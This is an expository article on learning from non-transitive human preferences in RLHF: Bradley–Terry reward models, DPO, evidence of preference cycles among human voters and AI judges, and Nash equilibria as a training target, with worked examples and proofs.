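# Learning from non-transitive human preferences: Nash equilibria, self-play and the limits of data coverage

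## What does the usual model of human preferences assume?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. For language models, a person usually reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Most such training assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people tend to pick the answer with the higher score. Preferences that fit such scores are transitive, meaning that people who favour A over B and B over C also favour A over C. Non-transitive preferences can form a cycle, in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores fits a cycle, so it is unclear what the best model would be. The usual replacement is an equilibrium policy, a concept from game theory. It is roughly a model whose answers people prefer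 at least half the time against any other model's.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from comparisons to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Such formulas are hard to write, and systems often get high scores without behaving as intended. With comparisons, designers don't have to write the formula. Comparisons are also much easier to give than demonstrations, since a judge can recognise the better of two performances without being able to match either.

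### Collecting comparisons

A language model receives a prompt x and writes a response y one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that it computes. The probabilities of the chosen pieces multiply to give π(y | x), the probability of the whole response. A policy is a rule that assigns these probabilities to responses for every prompt. Training on comparisons starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which can already answer questions because developers have trained it on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers.

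*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. The labeller prefers the first, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

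Practice varies from this pattern. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Other projects let labellers mark how strongly they prefer one response, though developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A win is only relative, so a wrong response can win if the other is more wrong. Budgets for human comparisons run from hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions, so many teams use another AI system for some or all of the judging.

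In offline learning, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons and can get no more. In online learning, it can ask for new comparisons during training and choose which ones to ask for. Learning is still offline if the model writes millions of new responses during training but no one compares them. Real projects often fall between the two settings. For example, Lambert mentions that Meta collected the data for its model Llama 2 in 14 stages.

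### Fitting scores and training a policy

Next the developer turns the comparisons into scores. The standard tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and sets the chance that a judge prefers y to y' at

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sign ≻ means "beats", and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a preference of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula can be derived by imagining a judge who perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The formula depends only on differences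 between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no preference, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

The reward model that computes these scores is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that puts out a single number in place of text. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

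−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, this loss is 0.31. If it scores the loser 1 point above the winner, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

The third step trains the policy to write responses that score well. Scores alone make a poor target, because the reward model has learned from responses of the reference policy and may be badly wrong about text of another kind. A policy that chases the score can drift into that region, where its score keeps rising while its real quality falls. The literature calls this overoptimisation. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it began, and maximise

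E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes a response than the reference policy does, and averaging this over many responses drawn from the new policy. Two identical policies have divergence zero. If the new policy drops half of the reference policy's equally likely responses and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The divergence becomes very large when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also helps to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

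The weight β sets the price of moving. For a given reward function the objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, one of them ahead by a score of 1. With β = 1 the trained policy gives the better one 73% as often as it gives either of them. With β = 0.1 that share is above 99.99%. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high scorers more likely.

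Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. It reads the last formula backwards. If the trained policy has that form, its own probabilities reveal the scores, as r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference the intractable Z(x) cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

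−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger change when the current policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. A developer can run this on a fixed file of comparisons, without keeping a reward model in memory or generating new text. The method spread quickly, and Llama 3 used it. However, DPO loses a safeguard that the penalised objective provides. Zeng and colleagues discuss a toy case with three responses, where the reference policy gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third, and the only comparison has the first beating the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, and much of the freed probability may then go to the third, about which there are no data. The penalised objective rules this out, because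 any probability on the third response makes the divergence infinite.

### What a score commits one to

The reward-model approach and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which implies that preferences are transitive. If people choose A over B more than half the time, A has a higher score than B. If they choose B over C more than half the time, B has a higher score than C. A's score is then higher than C's, so under the formula people must also choose A over C more than half the time.

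The formula assumes much more than a consistent order of preference. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, where the odds are the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss. Score differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply, and the odds of A over B and of B over C determine the odds of A over C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. If the first two figures are 90%, the third must be almost 99%. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), a second response beats the first with probability 9/10 (odds of 9) and a third beats the first with probability 2/3 (odds of 2), so the second must beat the third with odds of 9/2, a probability of 9/11, or 82%.

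Suppose that people chose the second over the third only 60% of the time. The three responses would keep the same order, without a cycle, but no scores could reproduce all three numbers. The same failure could occur with two copies of an essay that differ by one misspelt word, and a quite different essay on the same subject. Readers might split evenly between either copy and the different essay, which under Bradley–Terry implies that all three have the same score. Yet the same readers might choose the clean copy over the misspelt one nearly every time.

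Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that scores exist if and only if each response has some positive number h(y) such that the odds of y over y' equal h(y)/h(y'). The score is then the logarithm of h. The odds around any closed loop of responses must therefore multiply to 1. If each response in the loop beats the next with the same probability t, this is possible only when t is one half. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a preference cycle contradicts the formula. Pukdee and colleagues also find that preferences always have scores if a developer builds the comparisons by drawing every winner from one source and every loser, independently, from another.

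### Preferences without scores

The alternative is to drop the scores and keep the preferences. A general preference model is a function P(y ≻ y' | x) that gives, for each prompt and each pair of responses, the chance that a judge prefers the first. Munos and colleagues read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person does. Its one requirement is symmetry:

P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1.

The general model gives each pair of different responses its own win probability, and a response has a one-half probability of beating itself. For three responses, the model has three free numbers, compared with two for Bradley–Terry. For 100 responses, it has 4,950, compared with 99. To fit the model, a developer trains a network that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins.

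Much of the theory rescales P to the preference margin ℓ(y, y') = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1, written here without the prompt. The margin runs from −1 (y always loses) through 0 (a tie) to 1 (y always wins), so a preference of 73% is a margin of 0.46. The symmetry condition becomes ℓ(y, y') = −ℓ(y', y), which means that whatever one response gains in a comparison, the other loses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) call this skew symmetry in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

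Munos and colleagues use a classic set of dice to show that preferences between policies can be circular. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. One policy draws uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, a second from {1, 6, 8} and a third from {3, 5, 7}. When the first meets the second, there are nine equally likely pairs. The 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, and the 9 beats all three numbers, so the first policy wins five of the nine pairs. The second policy beats the third, and the third beats the first, at the same rate.

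In this example, the policies form a circle, but the nine numbers they choose from are still perfectly ordered, so a policy that always answers 9 would not lose to any other. To make the responses themselves form a circle, let each die be a single response and let a roll of that die be its appeal to a judge, since judges may differ in how much they like the same answer. Each response then beats the next with probability 5/9, a margin of 1/9. The odds at each step are 5/4, and around the loop they multiply to about 1.95. If each response had a fixed score that determined these odds, they would multiply to 1, so no set of scores fits these three responses.

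A reward model fitted to these preferences will still produce scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives every response the same score and predicts only ties. If the data lack the comparison between the third response and the first, the reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly, multiplies their odds, and predicts that the first beats the third 61% of the time. The true figure is 44%. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry fails, the fitted scores depend on which policy generated the responses in the data. A general preference model with enough data on every pair does not have this weakness, but it can't assign a value to a response on its own, because how good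 a response is depends on the alternative.

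## How often do human preferences run in circles?

A cycle in a set of comparisons can have several causes. A person may judge different pairs by different qualities. A group's majority votes may form a cycle even though every member ranks the responses consistently. A judge may also make random errors or be swayed by something irrelevant, such as which response comes first. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, and developers can correct for some biases, but cycles in people's actual preferences remain however large the dataset grows.

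### One person with several criteria

Economists met this problem long before anyone trained a reward model, because they describe preferences by a utility function, which gives every option a score. Utility requires transitivity, so May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew on experiments to argue that utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, what individuals prefer in many economic situations.

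One person's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a reader ranks three answers from best to worst as A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for brevity. The reader always picks the answer that is better on more of these criteria. Then A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people systematically violated transitivity when they chose between specially constructed gambles, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) recount in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. Someone following a lexicographic semi-order, a rule that can produce such cycles, compares the options on one feature and turns to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. Suppose the gambles are a 30% chance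 of £50, a 35% chance of £47 and a 40% chance of £44. Someone who compares the chances first but ignores a gap of five percentage points will go by the prize, and so choose the first gamble over the second and the second over the third. But the first and third differ by ten points, and if that is enough to matter, the person will choose the third over the first.

Tversky looked at which option a person picked more than half the time over repeated choices. By that standard, no earlier experiment on preferences, including May's, had found a conclusive violation of transitivity. Psychologists have also disputed the violations Tversky reported. Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. Other critics reanalysed his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence was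 still lacking. One of their objections is that choice frequencies can form a cycle even when preferences never do. A person might hold the order A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. That person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time, even though their preferences were transitive on every occasion. The dispute continues, and Pogrebna and Butler (2018) disagree with the critics in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*.

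Whether a person has circular tastes or consistent tastes that change matters less for training a language model than it does in psychology, because a preference model records only how often one response beats another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, no set of scores, one per response, can reproduce those frequencies in either case.

### Consistent people who disagree

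The same arithmetic applies to a group, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. If one voter ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preference is circular. The odds at each step are 2 to 1, so their product around the loop is 8, while Bradley–Terry scores require a product of 1.

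Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when scores can represent majority preferences. They require only that if more than half of the labellers prefer one response to another, the preferred response has a higher score. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry formula, because the score can be higher by any amount. They prove that, if no two responses tie, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without cycles, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and a response's place in that order can serve as its score.

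They also prove that any cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so checking triples is enough to determine whether cycles exist.

With just three responses, a cycle is fairly unusual. There are six ways to rank them, and a population can divide among the six rankings in any proportions. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible divisions give a cycle. They then turn to larger numbers, with n responses and at least three labellers, each of whom independently draws a complete ranking at random. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a top response with probability proportional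 to its weight, picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and continues to the end. In both versions the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Under the Luce model, the constants depend on the number of labellers and on the smallest and largest weights allowed.

A rough calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Three labellers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 12 give a cycle, or one in 18. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate triples and all rankings are equally likely, the triples are independent, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The theorem leaves open how common cycles are. In this calculation, the expected share of triples that form a cycle is one in 18 however many responses there are,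 and a cycle somewhere becomes nearly certain only because the number of triples grows so fast.

Real annotators fit these assumptions only in part. They often cannot say which of two similar answers is better, let alone rank hundreds. Because the weights are bounded, no simulated response is so bad that almost everyone rejects it, but language models can produce such text. The simulated labellers also all draw from the same weights, so they differ by chance rather than because they belong to groups with different values.

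Under the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks y above y' is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the preferences of an unlimited population of such labellers would fit scores perfectly. Cycles appear because a small panel's majority can differ by chance from the population's. If one response has three times the weight of another, 75% of the population prefers it, but the majority of a three-person panel will prefer the other about 16% of the time. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect cycles in the votes of small panels. Cycles in a whole population would require systematic disagreement like that in Condorcet's example, and whether people disagree in that way is an empirical question.

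### Human votes on AI output

The usual ways of collecting comparisons make cycles hard to see. A cycle needs at least three responses, so a dataset with two per prompt can't show one. When a labeller ranks several responses at once, as for InstructGPT, the pairs from that ranking can't form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human judgements of long answers to questions. The preferences from its largest source are inferred from the scores that Reddit and Stack Exchange users gave to comments, and an order by score can't contain a cycle. Data cleaning can remove cycles too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls human preferences "often intransitive", yet its cleaning procedure corrects or down-weights comparisons whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model.

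There is some direct evidence of cycles between whole models, though not between individual responses. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) used seven sets of votes to calculate how often each AI model beats each of the others. Most of the sets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same request. Four sets contain a cycle: one on questions about images, one of the two on generating images, one on generating video, and an older set of chat conversations. In the votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other set on generating images and the newer sets on text and web search have no cycles.

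Some of these cycles may be accidents of sampling. In the image-generation cycle, the three win rates are 52%, 52% and 51%. It takes about 2,400 votes to distinguish 52% from an even split at 95% confidence, and about 9,600 for 51%. Gharat and colleagues report no significance test for the cycles, and for the older chat set they required only one comparison per pair of models. Even a real cycle between models would not show that people's preferences between responses are circular, because policies can form a cycle even when the responses themselves are perfectly ordered, as in the dice example.

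The same votes conflict with the Bradley–Terry formula in a milder way. Under the formula, if A beats D and D beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats D. In the image-generation votes, A beat D 63% of the time and D beat C 52% of the time, but A beat C only 60% of the time. All seven sets contain a violation of this type, although some could be due to chance. In all seven, one model beats every other, so the cycles occur only among the others.

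### AI judges

Developers often use AI judges in place of people, so cycles in AI judgements affect training whether or not humans share them. Researchers can also cheaply test an AI judge on every pair in a triple. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval, a standard collection of instructions. For each instruction, they took responses from three models, had a judge compare each pair in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared. This is barely better than chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles).

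Much of the non-transitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the responses. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three choices when the responses swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's balanced judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared, so a leaderboard can hide a small share of circular judgements on single prompts.

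On long answers, Jahan and colleagues found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates cannot be compared directly with those of Xu and colleagues, because Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if one answer has already won both of its comparisons.

Irrelevant features of style also influence AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that a judge had rejected, rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. Judges changed their choice in about 35% of cases when they compared two responses, and in 9% when they scored each response separately. A judge that decides one pair on substance and another on tone can produce cycles, as can a person with several criteria.

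More capable models seem less likely to produce cycles. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between a model's capability and its probability of producing a cycle on one set of questions. Position bias accounts for part of this correlation. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

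Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's cycles arise the way Condorcet's do, from several consistent orderings, here inside one model. They had seven models with publicly available weights compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

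They then tested whether a single preference order plus random noise could produce inconsistencies as large as the ones they saw, and rejected this in nearly all cases. Violations remained when they held the wording and the order of presentation fixed. Their alternative represents each model with several sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each comparison, the model draws one set at random and chooses by it, with some chance of choosing by coin toss instead. This mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single set did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of preference orders ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.6 for existing human votes on such dilemmas.

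Some of these orders probably reflect confusion rather than separate sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five orders to compare city populations, which have only one correct order. Several orders also can't account for every inconsistency. Gemma 3 12B needed only one order for jokes, cities and isotopes, but its choices there still violated the conditions that a single noisy order must meet. The experiment compared jokes, people, cities and isotopes, so it does not measure how often cycles occur between responses to a prompt.

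### Preference models that can represent cycles

A network that reads two responses together can learn any cycle, but comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce this to 100 runs with their General Preference Model, which reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, a and b, which place the response at a point in a plane. The logarithm of the odds that response i beats response j is

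a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as the symmetry condition requires. If b is 1 for every response, the expression is a_i − a_j, an ordinary difference in scores. If the responses lie on a circle of radius 1, it equals the sine of the angle from i to j. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then each beat the next one around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Giving each response a longer list of numbers adds more terms of the same form, and with enough terms the model can reproduce any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses.

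In tests on cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did about as well as random guessing. However, Zhang and colleagues built cycles into the test sets by switching the criterion from one pair to the next. The tests therefore measure whether a model can represent cycles, not how common cycles are.

In the plane, this geometry also cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle, because a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it and the three members surround the centre. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that four numbers per response are enough to represent a winner above some cycles. However many numbers each response is given, though, there is a cycle that cannot have a winner above it. The human votes on AI models contained this kind of pattern, with one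 model beating all the others and cycles among the models it beat.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, so a response with a high score can be preferred to every response in a cycle while the cycle remains. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognise good responses, the hybrid improved on the earlier models by 1.23% in one comparison that used the small model Gemma-2B-it. Huang, Li and colleagues highlight its results on ties, which a preference model can get wrong even when people's preferences contain no cycles.

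## Why does the goal become an equilibrium instead of a best policy?

When responses have scores, the best response is the one with the highest score, and the best policy always gives that response if there is no penalty for departing from the reference policy. Suppose instead that a prompt has three possible responses, and that judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. A model that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, which loses to one that always answers B, which in turn loses to the one that always answers A. No response is best, because each one loses to another.

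A reward model fitted to these preferences still ranks one response first. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, C wins 55% and B wins 35%. The fit so ranks A first, with C 0.14 points behind it and B another 0.55 points behind C. These scores imply that A beats C 53% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. A ranks first because it beats B so often, which doesn't help it against C. If training maximises this score with only a small penalty, the policy will answer A nearly every time, and a rival that answers C will beat it in about 70% of comparisons.

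### The preference game

Without a score, a policy can still be judged by how it fares against other policies. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better response. Each player's payoff is the chance that its own response wins minus the chance that the other's does. This is the preference margin, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies give:

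ℓ(π, π') = E[ℓ(y, y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and a tie is worth 0 to both. The players are only a way to define the target. A developer wants one policy, and the opponent represents any policy that someone might have trained instead.

An equilibrium policy π* is one that no other policy beats more than half the time, so that ℓ(π*, π') ≥ 0 for every π'. It may have to answer at random, which language models do already. In the example, the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Against this mixture, and counting a response as even with itself,

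- A wins 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.5 of the time,
- B wins 1/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.6 = 0.5 of the time,
- C wins 1/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.4 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the time.

An opponent that mixes the three responses gets an average of these figures, which is again 0.5. No opponent can do better than tie.

In a cycle of three, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.8 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A, so A, B and C appear in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8. C is the most frequent, although A has the higher average win rate, because C's only defeat is narrow. Winning by a larger margin can make a response less frequent. If judges preferred A to B 99% of the time instead of 90%, A's probability would fall from 14% to 13% and C's would rise from 57% to 62%, because A would be a stronger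 opponent and C beats A.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

The same reasoning works for any general preference model, as Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). Imagine that the first player has to announce its policy and the opponent then chooses the most damaging reply. The opponent learns the probabilities but not which response the policy will draw. Let v be the best margin that the first player can guarantee:

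v = max_π min_π' ℓ(π, π').

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers zero-sum games in which both players have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. It states that announcing first costs nothing, so v is also the margin that the first player gets when the opponent has to announce:

v = min_π' max_π ℓ(π, π').

The preference game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and swapping the players only reverses the sign of the margin. An opponent who announces first can therefore guarantee itself v too, which leaves the first player with −v. So v = −v, which is possible only if v = 0. A policy that attains the maximum in the first formula therefore at least ties with every opponent, as the definition of an equilibrium policy requires. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, which gives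 the target its name.

The proof requires that players can choose responses at random. If each had to choose a single response, the player who announced first would do best with C and lose to B by 0.2, while the player who announced second would win by 0.2. Choosing at random closes the gap between −0.2 and 0.2.

The available policies must also allow mixing. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) assumes that any weighted average of two policies is also a policy the developer could choose. A neural network of fixed size may not meet this condition, because there may be no setting of its parameters that reproduces the average of two others. An equilibrium still exists as a random choice among several networks, but a single network may not be able to play it. The guarantee also covers only the opponents considered, so a policy outside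 that set might beat the equilibrium more than half the time.

### From elections to language models

The idea began as a voting rule. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984, for elections in which majority preferences may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule uses the voters' rankings to assign each candidate a probability, then draws the winner at random with those probabilities. Researchers have rediscovered it several times, so it has many names, including maximal lottery and minimax winner.

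Dudík and colleagues introduced this equilibrium, which they called the von Neumann winner, for systems that learn by showing users two options at a time, such as two rankings of search results. Most earlier work on this problem had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other. One alternative was to choose the option with the highest average win rate, but Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of an option can change which option wins. In the running example, A's average win rate is 60% and C's is 55%. Adding a reworded version of C that judges find exactly as good lowers A's average to 50% and C's to only 53%, which puts C ahead. In the equilibrium, the two versions of C split C's original probability of 4/7, and the probabilities of the other options stay the same. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways.

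In 2023, Munos and colleagues made the equilibrium the training target for language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues soon proposed the same target under the name minimax winner.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

No one can compute an exact equilibrium for a real language model, so the theory needs a measure of how close a policy comes. The usual one is the duality gap. As Huang and colleagues define it on the margin scale, it is

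DG(π) = max_π' ℓ(π', π) − min_π'' ℓ(π, π'').

The first term is the largest margin by which any opponent beats π. The second is π's lowest margin against any opponent, which is the same number with its sign reversed, so the gap is twice the largest losing margin. It runs from 0, for an equilibrium policy, to 2, for a policy that some opponent always beats. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses win probabilities instead of margins, which halves the gap, so it runs from 0 to 1.

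To find the gap for a single prompt, it is enough to try every single response as the opponent, because a mixed opponent only averages their results. In the example this gives:

| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Gap, margin scale | Gap, probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Always B | A | 90% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Always C | B | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
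| Each a third of the time | A | 57% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Equilibrium (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) | none wins | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The response with the highest fitted score has a gap twice as large as C's. Even choosing at random among the three responses is harder to beat than always choosing any one of them.

An approximate equilibrium is a policy with a small gap. If the gap is ε on the margin scale, the policy wins at least 1/2 − ε/4 of its comparisons against every opponent. If the gap is ε on the probability scale, it wins at least 1/2 − ε/2. A gap of 0.04 therefore guarantees a win rate of 49% on the margin scale but 48% on the probability scale. Papers don't always state which scale they use.

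The promise also holds only on average over prompts, so a policy with a small gap can still lose often on a few of them. Suppose a policy plays the equilibrium on 98% of prompts, and on the other 2% always gives a response that loses to some other response 70% of the time. Its gap is 2% of 0.8, or 0.016, which guarantees a win rate of at least 49.6% overall.

### What happens when a score does exist

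The equilibrium extends the old target, since the two agree whenever every response has a score. The top-scored response then beats or ties with every other, so a policy that always gives it can't lose more than half the time and is an equilibrium policy. If only one response has the top score, that policy is the only equilibrium. Any other policy sometimes gives a lower-scored response, which loses to the top one more than half the time, and at best ties when it doesn't, so it loses overall. If several responses share the top score, every mixture of them is an equilibrium policy.

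The argument requires only that one response beats all the others, which is a much weaker assumption than the Bradley–Terry formula. How the other responses compare among themselves doesn't matter, so a cycle changes the target only when no response beats all the others. In each set of human votes on AI models, one model beat all the others, so an equilibrium over those models would put all its probability on that model. But these votes compare whole models, so we can't tell from them whether responses to ordinary prompts usually have such a winner.

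### Staying close to the reference policy

In practice most methods aim for a modified equilibrium, which keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues charge it to both players. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

where P(π ≻ π') is the chance that π's response wins. The opponent's penalty appears with a plus sign because its cost is the first player's gain. A tie is now worth 1/2. (On the margin scale, the same game needs a penalty weight of 2β.)

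For a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same form as the solution for a score, with win rates in place of scores. In the regularised equilibrium each policy is the best reply to itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve and not a recipe. Zhou, Fazel and Du identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players favour better options without choosing them every time.

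An ordinary equilibrium need not be unique, as the case of tied top scores shows, but the regularised equilibrium is. Munos and colleagues prove this with an argument that is short in the symmetric case. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both solve the equation. Take logarithms of the two versions and subtract one from the other:

β[log π₁(y) − log π₂(y)] = P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂) + constant.

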